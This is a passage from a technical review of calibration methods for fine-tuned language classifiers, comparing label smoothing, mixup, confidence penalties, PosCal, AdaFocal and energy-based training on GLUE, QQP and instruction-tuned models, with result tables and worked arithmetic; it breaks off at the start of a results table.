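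Label smoothing sets the same target confidence for every example, however hard the example is and however often the model is wrong. With a target of 0.9, a classifier that fits all its training labels will also tend towards 0.9 confidence on new text, which suits a task with an error rate of 10%. RTE is much harder, and lowering the confidence of He and colleagues' plain RoBERTa model to 0.9 on it would still leave the model about 18 points overconfident, down from 28.

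### Label smoothing on Quora and Twitter pairs

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for up to three passes over the training data, both with unsmoothed labels and with label smoothing at α = 0.1. They computed the ECE with ten bins and averaged it over five runs. Of their three training tasks, only QQP is among the six binary GLUE tasks. For QQP, they trained the models on 363,871 Quora question pairs and tested them on 20,217 other Quora pairs and on 5,060 pairs of tweets from TwitterPPDB, which counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on held-out Quora pairs and applied it to both test sets.

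| Model | Training labels | Temperature scaling | ECE on QQP (%) | ECE on TwitterPPDB (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| BERT | Plain | No | 2.71 | 8.51 |
| BERT | Plain | Yes | 0.97 | 7.15 |
| BERT | Smoothed | No | 6.33 | 6.30 |
| BERT | Smoothed | Yes | 8.16 | 5.78 |
| RoBERTa | Plain | No | 2.33 | 9.55 |
| RoBERTa | Plain | Yes | 0.88 | 7.86 |
| RoBERTa | Smoothed | No | 6.11 | 8.91 |
| RoBERTa | Smoothed | Yes | 8.69 | 5.31 |

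Smoothing more than doubled the ECE on Quora pairs but lowered it on tweets. Results were similar on the other two tasks, natural language inference and choosing the continuation of a sentence. Smoothing always made calibration worse in-domain but improved it in five of six out-of-domain comparisons. The largest improvement was for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, a deliberately difficult set of continuations, where ECE fell from 11.93% to 2.14%.

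Some rough arithmetic explains the in-domain result. Suppose a model trained on plain labels would give a class the probability $p$. With smoothed labels, the same model should settle at about

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

Plain BERT gets 90.3% of the QQP test pairs right. If it is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence is 93.0%, 2.7 points above its accuracy. The formula lowers that confidence to 84.4%, which makes the model underconfident by 5.9 points. The measured ECE with smoothing is 6.33%. For RoBERTa, the estimate is 6.4 points and the measured ECE is 6.11%. These estimates assume that smoothing leaves accuracy unchanged. The same reasoning fails for BERT on the in-domain continuation task, a four-way choice, where it gives about 5 points but the measured ECE is 10.

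Smoothing overcorrects on QQP, even though the error rate there is almost exactly 10%. After training on more than 360,000 pairs, BERT already gives lower probabilities to doubtful ones, and smoothing lowers those probabilities further, along with the high ones.

The plain model is more overconfident on tweets. BERT's accuracy is 87.6% and its implied mean confidence is 96.1%, which the formula would lower to 86.9%, within a point of the accuracy. The measured ECE of 6.30% is well above that difference, so either confidence fell by a different amount on tweets or some bins remained overconfident while others became underconfident. Still, the arithmetic gives a rule of thumb for tasks like this one. Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers confidence by eight or nine points, so it improves calibration if the model starts more than about four points overconfident and worsens it if the model starts less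 overconfident than that.

Temperature scaling did little to improve calibration on the tweets because BERT's temperature, fitted on the Quora pairs, was 1.34, while the best value for TwitterPPDB was 2.91. Finding the larger value requires labelled tweets.

In the table, temperature scaling raised the in-domain ECE of both smoothed models by about two points or more, which is hard to explain. It should correct a uniformly underconfident model by choosing a temperature below 1, and the search also included a temperature of 1, which would have left the ECE unchanged. Scoring the temperatures against smoothed labels instead of the real ones could cause this increase, but Desai and Durrett do not discuss it. Label smoothing combined with temperature scaling might therefore do better than these figures suggest.

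They conclude that the scores from plain training are "fundamentally good but just need some minor rescaling". For a task with as much data as QQP, this is the best argument against using any regulariser, because plain training and one parameter fitted on held-out labels give an ECE below 1%. The argument is weaker elsewhere. Their smallest training set had 73,547 examples, about 30 times as many as RTE, so the experiments did not cover the small tasks on which plain fine-tuning is most overconfident. Even with ample training data, the rescaled models were still miscalibrated by seven or eight points on tweets.

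### Mixup on Quora pairs

Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains on weighted averages of two randomly chosen examples:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If mixup combines a duplicate pair of questions with weight 0.7 and a non-duplicate pair with weight 0.3, the target is a 70% probability of "duplicate", and the ideal logit gap is 0.85. Sentences can't be averaged directly, so researchers mix vectors inside the network, either the input embeddings or the features from a later layer. Mixing the features from a later layer is called manifold mixup.

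Mixup softens labels less evenly than label smoothing does. When the two mixed examples share a label, the target for that label stays at 1. On QQP, where 63% of the question pairs are non-duplicates, this happens in about 53% of random draws of two examples. The mixing weight λ is also random, drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With the common setting α = 0.4, nearly half the draws give one of the two examples more than 90% of the weight.

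Zhang and Vaidya (2021), in *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, applied several versions to tasks that included sentiment and acceptability. They report better calibration in general, but better accuracy only on the simpler tasks. On Quora pairs the results are much less favourable. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, used the same data splits as Desai and Durrett, took over their ECE figures for plain and smoothed training, and added ordinary mixup, manifold mixup and a guided version of their own. These are the results for BERT, with the ECE after temperature scaling in brackets:

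| Training | Accuracy on QQP (%) | ECE on QQP (%) | ECE on TwitterPPDB (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 90.3 | 2.71 (0.97) | 8.51 (7.15) |
| Label smoothing | 87.5 | 6.33 (8.16) | 6.30 (5.78) |
| Mixup | 89.1 | 9.04 (3.36) | 11.70 (5.03) |
| Manifold mixup | 89.4 | 8.55 (6.11) | 12.10 (7.98) |
| Guided mixup | 90.1 | 2.05 (1.02) | 5.69 (3.16) |
| Guided mixup with label smoothing | 90.3 | 1.70 (0.95) | 5.37 (3.54) |

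Ordinary mixup more than tripled BERT's ECE on QQP, to 9.04%. Because this is below the error rate of 10.9%, we can't tell from the error-rate bound whether BERT became underconfident or overconfident. At the lower accuracy with label smoothing, 87.5%, the underconfidence predicted above would be only about 3 points. Other studies found no such loss of accuracy from smoothing.

In the guided version, Park and Caragea sort the training examples by how easy they are, measured by the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, averaged over all training passes. They split the data at the median and mix each example with two from the other half, one similar and one dissimilar. The unmixed examples get 80% of the weight in the loss, and each of the two mixtures gets 10%.

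The method measures similarity by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit, dropping the signs and comparing the directions of the vectors. Taken literally, this cannot work on a two-class task such as QQP. The two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so without the signs every example's vector points in the same direction and all pairs are equally similar. Choosing partners by similarity would then be arbitrary. The ablation is consistent with this, since picking partners at random on QQP raised BERT's ECE from 1.70% to 5.97% but lowered RoBERTa's from 2.18% to 0.98%. The split into easy and hard examples is the more convincing part of the method, because removing it raised ECE for both models, to 4.43% for BERT and 3.59% for RoBERTa.

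On Quora pairs, the guided method barely improves on plain fine-tuning once both have temperature scaling (its lowest error is 0.95%, against 0.97%). On tweets, it cuts the error from 7.15% to 3.16%.

### Training points on and off the data manifold

Averaging the embeddings of two sentences may produce a point unlike anything real text would produce. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, try to avoid this by staying near the data manifold, the region of the embedding space that real texts occupy. They add two terms to the cross-entropy, each with a weight of 1:

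$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_{\text{on}} R_{\text{on}} + \lambda_{\text{off}} R_{\text{off}}$$

The on-manifold term works like mixup. For each training text, the algorithm picks a random partner from the same batch and changes the text's embedding, by at most 0.0001 per coordinate, to move its BERT features towards the partner's. The changed embedding gets a label that is 90% the original and 10% the partner's, and $R_{\text{on}}$ measures how far the model's prediction for that embedding is from the mixed label.

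For the off-manifold term, the algorithm moves the embedding ten times as far, by 0.001, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This step is meant to take the embedding outside the region of real text, where no class is correct. $R_{\text{off}}$ is the negative entropy of the prediction at that point. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so minimising this term pushes the prediction towards uniform.

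The training tasks are to classify newsgroup posts into 20 classes, scientific articles into 134 and Yahoo questions into 10. None of them comes from GLUE. The training sets range from about 9,000 to 23,000 texts, and there are also versions with fewer classes. The ECE figures for BERT are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Method | Newsgroups | Scientific articles | Yahoo questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
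| Plain | 11.61 | 6.74 | 10.54 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.17 | 4.43 | 4.24 |
| Label smoothing | 6.15 | 4.67 | 3.61 |
| Confidence penalty | 6.10 | 3.35 | 2.96 |
| Mixup | 9.02 | 4.21 | 5.18 |
| Manifold mixup | 7.78 | 6.68 | 6.07 |
| On- and off-manifold terms | 4.43 | 3.04 | 3.42 |

Label smoothing improves calibration on all three tasks, though it worsened calibration on Quora pairs. The plain models here are 7 to 12 points overconfident, well above the four points at which smoothing with α = 0.1 should begin to help. Kong and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its ECE on development data, whereas Desai and Durrett fixed α in advance.

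For in-domain calibration, the ablation by Kong and colleagues does not support their claim that removing either term makes the results worse. On the newsgroup data, the on-manifold term alone, with a step ten times larger, matched the 4.43% calibration error of both terms together, and accuracy was about a point higher. In the 15-class version, its error was 2.77%, compared with 3.69% for both terms. The off-manifold term helps with out-of-domain texts. Kong and colleagues gave the newsgroup classifier film reviews from SST-2 and scored how well low confidence identified them. Plain BERT scored 21.65, BERT with the on-manifold term scored 43.87, and BERT with both terms scored 63.92.

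The method would need some changes for GLUE's binary tasks. Mixing each example with a random partner softens about 95% of labels when there are 20 classes of similar size, but only about half when there are two. The score for detecting out-of-distribution texts would also be useless, because it is based only on predictions with confidence below 0.5, and a two-class classifier's confidence is always at least 0.5.

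### The confidence penalty and combinations of methods

The confidence penalty, which did well in the comparison above, leaves the labels alone. It adds the negative entropy of the prediction to the loss on ordinary training examples:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_y + \beta\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

The ideal logit gap depends strongly on the strength β. In a two-class task, setting the slope of this loss to zero gives $p\,g = 1/\beta$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $g$ is the logit gap. At β = 0.5 the ideal gap is 2.2, the same as for label smoothing with α = 0.1. It rises to about 10 at β = 0.1 and about 1,000 at β = 0.001, which no fine-tuning run will reach.

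*Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2023) used β = 0.001 because larger values reduced accuracy. At that value the penalty had little effect on its own, as expected from the formula. Kong and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 and chose among them by ECE, which probably explains why the same method looks so much better in their table.

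*Bag of Tricks* uses three datasets, including a version of SST-2 with about 7,000 training sentences, roughly a tenth of the GLUE training set. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten passes on all of these sentences and, separately, on a tenth of them, and tested it on about 1,800 sentences. Besides the methods above, they tried replacing cross-entropy with the Brier score as the training loss, and using ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models.

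| Method | Accuracy, 700 examples (%) | ECE, 700 examples (%) | Accuracy, 7,000 examples (%) | ECE, 7,000 examples (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 91.23 | 7.42 | 94.35 | 4.13 |
| Confidence penalty | 91.04 | 6.62 | 94.05 | 4.05 |
| Label smoothing | 91.16 | 6.03 | 94.21 | 3.75 |
| Mixup | 90.86 | 6.46 | 94.57 | 3.61 |
| Brier loss | 89.48 | 7.15 | 94.48 | 2.95 |
| Brier loss and penalty | 90.32 | 5.68 | 94.97 | 3.21 |
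| Brier loss, penalty and mixup | 90.89 | 4.52 | 94.76 | 2.12 |
| The same with an ensemble | 91.76 | 2.36 | 95.31 | 1.56 |

Adding the penalty, smoothing or mixup alone to cross-entropy lowers ECE by at most 1.4 points, and some of the differences are too small to mean much on 1,800 sentences. Mixup also gave inconsistent results when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with BERT, lowering ECE with 700 examples but raising it from 5.19% to 5.89% with 7,000.

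The combinations did better. With 700 examples, the Brier loss lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by almost two points, and adding the penalty and mixup restored most of that while lowering ECE further. The tiny penalty has more effect alongside the Brier loss, possibly because the Brier loss flattens out much faster than cross-entropy as confidence nears 1. Setting the slope to zero for the Brier loss with the penalty gives an ideal gap of about 6.4 instead of 1,000.

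Ensembles improve calibration when their members disagree. Kim and colleagues found that the members grew more alike when they trained on all the data, and that mixup or the Brier loss with the penalty kept them more varied. The drawback is that an ensemble of two takes twice as long to train and run. The comparison does not include temperature scaling, which fits a single number, so it is unclear how much of the gain that method would have given.

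Kim and colleagues also report evidence on the cause of overconfidence. In the runs with a tenth of the data, RoBERTa ended with larger weights near the output under plain cross-entropy than under the regularised losses, as in the image network of Mukhoti and colleagues. RoBERTa's test loss also rose late in training. The runs used weight decay and dropout, so these standard precautions were not enough to prevent it.

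### Label smoothing in instruction-tuned models

Later work on label smoothing has moved from small classifiers to models that answer questions in text. Developers train these models on example requests and responses (instruction tuning), and often then use reinforcement learning from human ratings. Researchers still regard both steps as bad for calibration, according to the literature review in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

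Huang and colleagues instruction-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on three public datasets, with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. They tested the tuned models on multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Smoothing lowered ECE in every case and changed accuracy by no more than about one point. With the Tulu 3 dataset, ECE on MMLU fell from 9.6% to 2.8% for Mistral, from 5.0% to 1.2% for Llama 3 and from 34.1% to 2.0% for Gemma 2.

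The two-class arithmetic does not explain these gains. In instruction tuning, every token in the vocabulary is a class. Gemma 2 has 256,000 tokens, and smoothing spreads 10% of the target probability across them, so the ideal logit gap between the right token and any other is about 14.7. With that gap between the right answer letter and the other three, a model would still be almost 100% confident. Huang and colleagues argue instead that instruction tuning makes a model's internal features less varied, and that smoothing counteracts this. They treat the exam questions as out-of-domain because the training data consists of instructions. Out-of-domain tests are also where smoothing helped BERT and RoBERTa.

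The gain from smoothing was clear for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but shrank for the 3-billion version and again for the 1-billion one. Huang and colleagues prove that the entropy of a prediction has a lower bound, which rises with the size of the vocabulary and falls as the model's internal vectors get longer. A small model with a huge vocabulary therefore cannot easily concentrate its probability on one token, so it has less overconfidence for smoothing to remove. With only two classes the bound is practically zero, so this limitation does not affect GLUE classifiers.

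Gemma 2 does not fit the explanation well, because it improved the most of the three models despite being small and having the largest vocabulary. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on its logits, which they say lets a small model become overconfident. But a cap would by itself make high confidence harder to reach, so the reason for Gemma 2's large gain remains unclear.

In a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit carries over to other languages. They trained Mistral, Gemma 2 and the newer Llama 3.1 on the same three datasets and tested them on translated exam questions in 42 languages, and on a harder set in 29. Tuning often raised confidence with little or no gain in accuracy, even in languages such as Yoruba that the tuning data did not contain. Averaged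 over the languages, label smoothing at 0.1 lowered ECE for every combination of model and dataset. For instance, after tuning on OpenHermes, Gemma 2's average ECE on the 42 languages was 31.7% without smoothing and 4.4% with it.

The paper describes the improvement as consistent across individual languages, but its detailed results include failures, particularly for Mistral tuned on Alpaca. In Spanish, ECE rose from 21.3% without smoothing to 21.9% at a rate of 0.1 and 25.5% at 0.2, where accuracy also fell by five points. In Amharic, ECE rose from 14.4% to 20.4% and then 32.1%, with accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. The entropy of the Amharic predictions fell as the smoothing rate rose, so stronger smoothing made the model more confident rather than less.

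## A calibration penalty added to the loss

Label smoothing uses one target confidence for every example, but the target could instead depend on how often the model is right at a given confidence. If its answers at 0.98 are right only 90% of the time, training would aim for 0.90. *Posterior Calibrated Training on Sentence Classification Tasks* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to fine-tuning. Its method, PosCal, adds a penalty to the loss for any difference between the predicted probabilities and the frequencies of the true labels.

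### How PosCal works

PosCal sorts the model's training-set predictions for each class into ten bins by probability. In each bin it computes the share of examples that really belong to the class. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_k d(p_{ik}, q_{ik}),$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives class $k$ for example $i$, and $q_{ik}$ is the share of true labels in the bin that contains $p_{ik}$. For $d$, Jung and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

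The shares go out of date as the model learns, so the algorithm recomputes them at regular points in each pass by running the current model over the whole training set. Between these refreshes, it treats them as constants. Jung and colleagues tuned λ and the number of refreshes per pass for each task. They used λ = 0.2 with five refreshes for CoLA, and λ = 1 with ten for RTE.

With two classes, we can work out what the penalty does. The formula leaves the direction of the divergence open, but if it is $\sum_k q_k\ln(q_k/p_k)$, the loss on one example is lowest at

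$$p = \frac{y + \lambda q}{1+\lambda},$$

where $p$ and $q$ refer to the predicted class, and $y$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. PosCal then amounts to label smoothing with a different target for each bin. With λ = 1 and $q$ = 0.90, the target is 0.95 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones.

The average target over that bin is 0.90, the same as with plain labels. The penalty only brings the targets for right and wrong answers closer together, so the model gains less from memorising the exceptions.

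### The results on GLUE

Jung and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT. They tested it on the GLUE development sets and used a random 1% of each training set for validation, stopping training if the validation loss rose above its recent average. The scores below are accuracy, except for CoLA (a correlation coefficient) and MRPC (F1, which combines precision and recall). MNLI has two test sets, one from the same genres as the training data and one from different genres.

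| Task | Score, plain | Score, PosCal | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, PosCal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLA | 56.7 | 58.0 | 0.242 | 0.565 | 0.231 |
| SST-2 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.106 |
| MRPC | 88.2 | 88.9 | 0.228 | 0.400 | 0.177 |
| QQP | 88.8 | 89.1 | 0.121 | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| MNLI, same genres | 84.0 | 83.5 | 0.158 | 0.080 | 0.165 |
| MNLI, other genres | 83.7 | 84.2 | 0.153 | 0.062 | 0.149 |
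| QNLI | 89.9 | 90.0 | 0.138 | 0.159 | 0.176 |
| RTE | 61.7 | 62.8 | 0.422 | 0.175 | 0.394 |
| WNLI | 38.0 | 56.9 | 0.287 | 0.269 | 0.083 |
| Average | 75.9 | 78.4 | 0.210 | 0.212 | 0.176 |

The average score rises by 2.5 points and ECE falls by 16%. WNLI alone accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5 points and two-thirds of the reduction in ECE. Without WNLI, the average score rises from 80.6 to 81.1 and ECE falls from 0.201 to 0.188.

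WNLI is a poor task to base a claim on. Its small development set penalises memorisation, so plain BERT's score of 38% suggests that it had memorised the training set. PosCal's 56.9% is hardly better than the score of about 56% from always giving the more common answer. The penalty was also weak here, with λ = 0.2 and two refreshes per pass. PosCal may have stopped the model from memorising without teaching it anything about pronouns.

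On the six binary tasks covered here, the average score rises by 0.6 points and ECE falls by 8%, from 0.216 to 0.198. ECE improves on five tasks but gets clearly worse on QNLI. The 1.1-point gain on RTE amounts to about three more correct answers out of 277, and the table does not show how much results varied across repeated runs.

Temperature scaling does much better than PosCal on QQP, MNLI and RTE, and much worse on CoLA and MRPC. Its nine errors average 0.212, although the original table gives 0.252. Only 1% of the training data was used for validation, so the temperature was fitted on about 37 examples for MRPC and about 86 for CoLA. These small samples probably explain the two bad results, so this is not a fair test of temperature scaling on small tasks.

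Jung and colleagues also tested PosCal on xSLUE, a benchmark of writing-style tasks such as detecting politeness or sarcasm. On average over 20 tasks, PosCal raised the score from 64.0 to 64.5 and lowered ECE from 0.272 to 0.236, but temperature scaling lowered ECE more, to 0.227.

### Baseline errors that are too high

Several of the baseline calibration errors are higher than overconfidence can explain. A consistently overconfident classifier's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, but plain BERT's reported ECE on SST-2 is 0.144 and its error rate is 0.079. The reported ECE also exceeds the error rate on QQP, QNLI and RTE.

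The likeliest reason is that the code added up the errors of both classes, although the formula in the paper divides by the number of classes. This is an inference, but two of the xSLUE tasks support it:

- On the politeness task, a breakdown of BERT's predictions implies a mean confidence of 91.6% and an accuracy of 69.8%, a difference of 21.7 points. The printed ECE is 0.451, and half of that is 0.226.
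- On one of the sarcasm tasks, the printed ECE is 0.912. Singh and Goshtasbpour (2022), in *Platt-Bin*, found almost the same ECE for plain BERT on this task, with an accuracy of 54.4%. No two-class classifier with that accuracy can have an ECE above 0.73, since a wrong answer adds at most 1 to the total and a right one at most 0.5. But 0.912 is exactly twice the error rate.

If the inference is correct, the two-class errors in the table should be halved and the MNLI errors divided by three. PosCal would then lower the average error from about 0.099 to 0.082. Its relative improvement would hardly change, but its absolute improvement would be half as large.

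### Why the penalty fades

PosCal's main weakness is that it computes its frequencies from the training data. Suppose the model fits its training set so well that 998 of every 1,000 predictions in the top bin are right. Then $q$ is 0.998, and with λ = 1 the target for right answers is 0.999, which allows a logit gap of 6.9. The target would be the same whether the model was right on 95% of new texts or on 70%. Full confidence looks calibrated on the training set, so the penalty has almost nothing to correct.

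The problem may start well before the model fits its training set. Carrell and colleagues measured near-zero training ECE in image networks even while the networks still got many training examples wrong. PosCal's penalty doesn't vanish completely in that situation, because it compares each prediction with the average for a bin, and predictions within a bin differ. But it provides no information about how the model performs on new text.

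*ESD* (2023), which proposes a different calibration loss, makes the same objection to training-set penalties in general. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) also found near-zero training ECE for every method it compared in an experiment on images, so the methods differed only on test data.

The breakdown of BERT's RTE predictions is consistent with a weak penalty. We calculate from it that PosCal lowered mean confidence only from 77.3% to 76.4%, while accuracy rose from 60.3% to 62.5%. (These accuracies differ slightly from those in the main table.) Overconfidence fell by about three points, more than two of which came from higher accuracy.

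On the politeness task, though, the penalty lowered mean confidence from 91.6% to 79.9%, and accuracy rose by about a point. Early stopping may have helped by ending training before the model fitted all its examples, which would leave some errors for the penalty to correct. PosCal can therefore have a large effect, but it is hard to predict when.

### Two reruns

He et al. tested the published PosCal code in their RoBERTa experiments. It reduced average ECE from 0.102 to 0.092, a smaller improvement than their own energy-based methods achieved. About four-fifths of that reduction came from RTE. On the other eight test sets, the average fell only from 0.079 to 0.077.

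Dividing ECE by the error rate shows whether the model became less overconfident or just more accurate:

| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, PosCal | ECE, plain | ECE, PosCal | ECE ÷ error rate, plain | ECE ÷ error rate, PosCal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RTE | 0.724 | 0.789 | 0.279 | 0.206 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| MRPC | 0.862 | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
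| QNLI | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| QQP | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

On RTE, RoBERTa was still almost fully confident with PosCal. Its ECE fell because it got about nine more answers right out of 138, which could be partly luck. MRPC, the other small task, hardly changed. The model can easily fit both of these training sets, so we should expect the penalty to shrink on them. SST-2 is the only task of the five with a noticeable drop in the ratio.

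The jump on WNLI did not recur. RoBERTa's accuracy there was 57.1% both with and without the penalty.

Singh and Goshtasbpour reran PosCal with BERT on nine xSLUE tasks, with λ = 1 and one refresh per pass. ECE fell on five tasks, stayed the same on one and rose on three. The worst result was on politeness, where Jung and colleagues had seen a large improvement. ECE there rose from 22.3% to 59.1%, and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The less frequent refreshes might explain some of this, since the model would be training towards frequencies computed from an earlier version of itself.

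Singh and Goshtasbpour attribute PosCal's unreliability to noise, because some of its equal-width bins contain very few examples. Their method, Platt-Bin, first fits a smooth curve from the model's outputs to the labels, then averages the curve over bins with equal numbers of examples. It had a lower ECE than PosCal on eight of the nine tasks. However, like PosCal, it uses training data, so its frequencies are less noisy but no more representative of new text.

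### Later calibration losses

A more direct solution is to measure calibration on examples the model has not learned. *ESD* describes two earlier attempts. Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave wrong predictions more weight in the calibration term because they are scarce on the training set. Karandikar and colleagues (2021) set aside a small part of the training set and used it only for the calibration term.

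Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, use a validation set instead. Schaaf had also worked on PosCal. AdaFocal trains with focal loss, $-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and a higher γ generally weakens the push towards full confidence. Each confidence bin has its own γ, which the algorithm updates after every pass:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma \cdot e^{\,\text{conf}_{\text{val}} - \text{acc}_{\text{val}}}$$

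If the validation examples in a bin have a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.90, γ rises by about 8%. If they are underconfident, γ falls, and once it is low enough the algorithm switches to a loss that encourages higher confidence. The correction continues as long as the validation examples are miscalibrated, even if the model fits the training set perfectly. But a change of 8% per pass would achieve little in a typical three-pass fine-tuning run.

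Ghosh and colleagues tested AdaFocal mostly on images, but they also fine-tuned BERT to sort newsgroup posts into 20 classes. AdaFocal lowered ECE from 8.47% to 3.96% but raised test error from 16.05% to 17.22%. Temperature scaling lowered the plain model's ECE to 4.46% with no loss of accuracy. Both methods need held-out labels, so AdaFocal's advantage over temperature scaling was half a point of ECE, and its accuracy was more than a point lower.

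*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applied a penalty much like PosCal's to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. Earlier training on human preferences had left these models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned them on 3,000 such questions. At each pass, the algorithm grouped the questions by the model's confidence, computed each group's accuracy and penalised the squared difference between confidence and accuracy. Like PosCal, it took the accuracies from the fine-tuning data.

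When the models learned only to give the right answer, results were similar with and without the penalty, so Xiao, Hou and colleagues left the penalty out. Plain fine-tuning lowered the ECE of a version of Llama 3.1 from 19.5% to 2.4%, compared with 11.3% for temperature scaling. Plain fine-tuning can evidently make a badly overconfident model less so.

They used the penalty in a heavier form of fine-tuning, where the model also learned to predict the text of the questions. For the same Llama model, this gave 83.4% accuracy and an ECE of 9.0%. Without the penalty, the heavier training gave about 90% accuracy but poor calibration. With the penalty but no cross-entropy, the model drifted towards random guessing, which gave it an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

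## Training the classifier to model its inputs

Plain fine-tuning teaches a classifier which label goes with a text, but the loss does not depend on whether the text is typical of the training data. In 2019 Grathwohl and colleagues found that image classifiers became much better calibrated when they also learned a model of the images themselves, although better calibration was not the aim. Their training procedure does not carry over directly to text, because words are discrete. Tianxing He and colleagues, whose plain RoBERTa model supplied the ratios of ECE to error rate discussed earlier, adapted the idea by adding to the cross-entropy a second loss that needs no labels.

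### Three energy functions

An energy-based model gives each possible input $x$ a number, its energy, and treats inputs with lower energy as more probable:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum cannot be computed in practice, so the training method has to avoid computing it.

He and colleagues tried three ways of getting an energy from the network:

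| Variant | Energy $\hat{E}(x)$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | $g_S(\text{enc}(x))$ | A new linear layer with one output, applied to RoBERTa's vector for the text |
| Hidden | $-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | The classifier's own logits |
| Sharp-hidden | $-\max_k z_k$ | The largest logit only |

The hidden variant uses the energy function that any softmax classifier already contains. We can treat $e^{z_k}$ as the unnormalised probability of the text occurring with class $k$. Dividing it by the sum over the classes gives the usual softmax probability of the class. The sum itself is the unnormalised probability of the text, and the energy is its negative log. Cross-entropy does not constrain this sum, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. For example, logits of 6 and 0 and logits of 3 and −3 both give a confidence of 0.9975, but the energies are −6.0 and −3.0.

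He et al. proposed the sharp-hidden variant because the hidden variant computes the energy from all the logits and so ignores the link between the text and the predicted class. With two classes, the choice of variant makes little difference. The two energies differ by $\ln(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the logits. This difference is at most 0.69, and only 0.0025 when the gap is 6. The variants are nearly the same method on the binary tasks, so differences between their results give a rough idea of the noise.

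### Learning to tell real text from fillings

Noise contrastive estimation avoids computing $Z$ by turning the problem into classification. The model learns to tell real texts from artificial ones, using its energy function to score each text.

The artificial texts come from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the training texts in the ordinary way, but the energy model could tell its output from real text so easily that it learned little. They then made the task harder:

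1. They masked each token of a training text with probability 0.4 and fine-tuned GPT-2 to write out the complete text.
2. They masked the training texts again and had GPT-2 complete them, sampling each token from its 20 most likely candidates.
3. They trained RoBERTa to give the real texts lower energy than these fillings, with K = 8 fillings for each real text.
4. In the same training run, RoBERTa learned the labels of the real texts with cross-entropy. The total loss is the sum of the two losses, with equal weights.

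One SST-2 fragment, "absolutely and completely ridiculous", became "absolutely and completely hilarious". This reverses the sentiment but does no harm, because the fillings are unlabelled. BERT could also have filled the gaps, but it would have chosen each missing word independently, which can produce unnatural sentences.

The simplified loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\ln\left(1+Ke^{\hat{E}(x)}\right)\right] + K\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{filling}}\left[\ln\left(1+\tfrac{1}{K}e^{-\hat{E}(x)}\right)\right].$$

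The model's probability that a text is real is $1/(1+Ke^{\hat{E}(x)})$. With K = 8, an energy of about −2.1 means even odds, an energy of −3 means a 72% chance that the text is real, and −6 means 98%. He et al. mostly used K = 8, and found that K = 1 sometimes worked slightly better and that K = 16 gave almost no further improvement.

The loss is this simple because He and colleagues define the full energy as $E(x) = \hat{E}(x) - \ln P_N(x)$, where $P_N(x)$ is the text's probability under the noise model, and $P_N$ then cancels. $\hat{E}$ therefore measures how much a text resembles the noise model's output rather than a real example, which is slightly different from how rare the text is. A strange sentence that GPT-2 would never write can still have a low $\hat{E}$. He and colleagues nevertheless describe texts with a high $\hat{E}$ as less likely.

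### Results on RoBERTa-base

He and colleagues tested their method on eight GLUE tasks and measured ECE with 20 bins. They kept the half of each development set not used for testing for methods that need held-out labels. The table covers the binary tasks except WNLI, with a correlation coefficient in place of accuracy for CoLA:

| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, hidden | ECE, plain | ECE, scalar | ECE, hidden | ECE, sharp-hidden |
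|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
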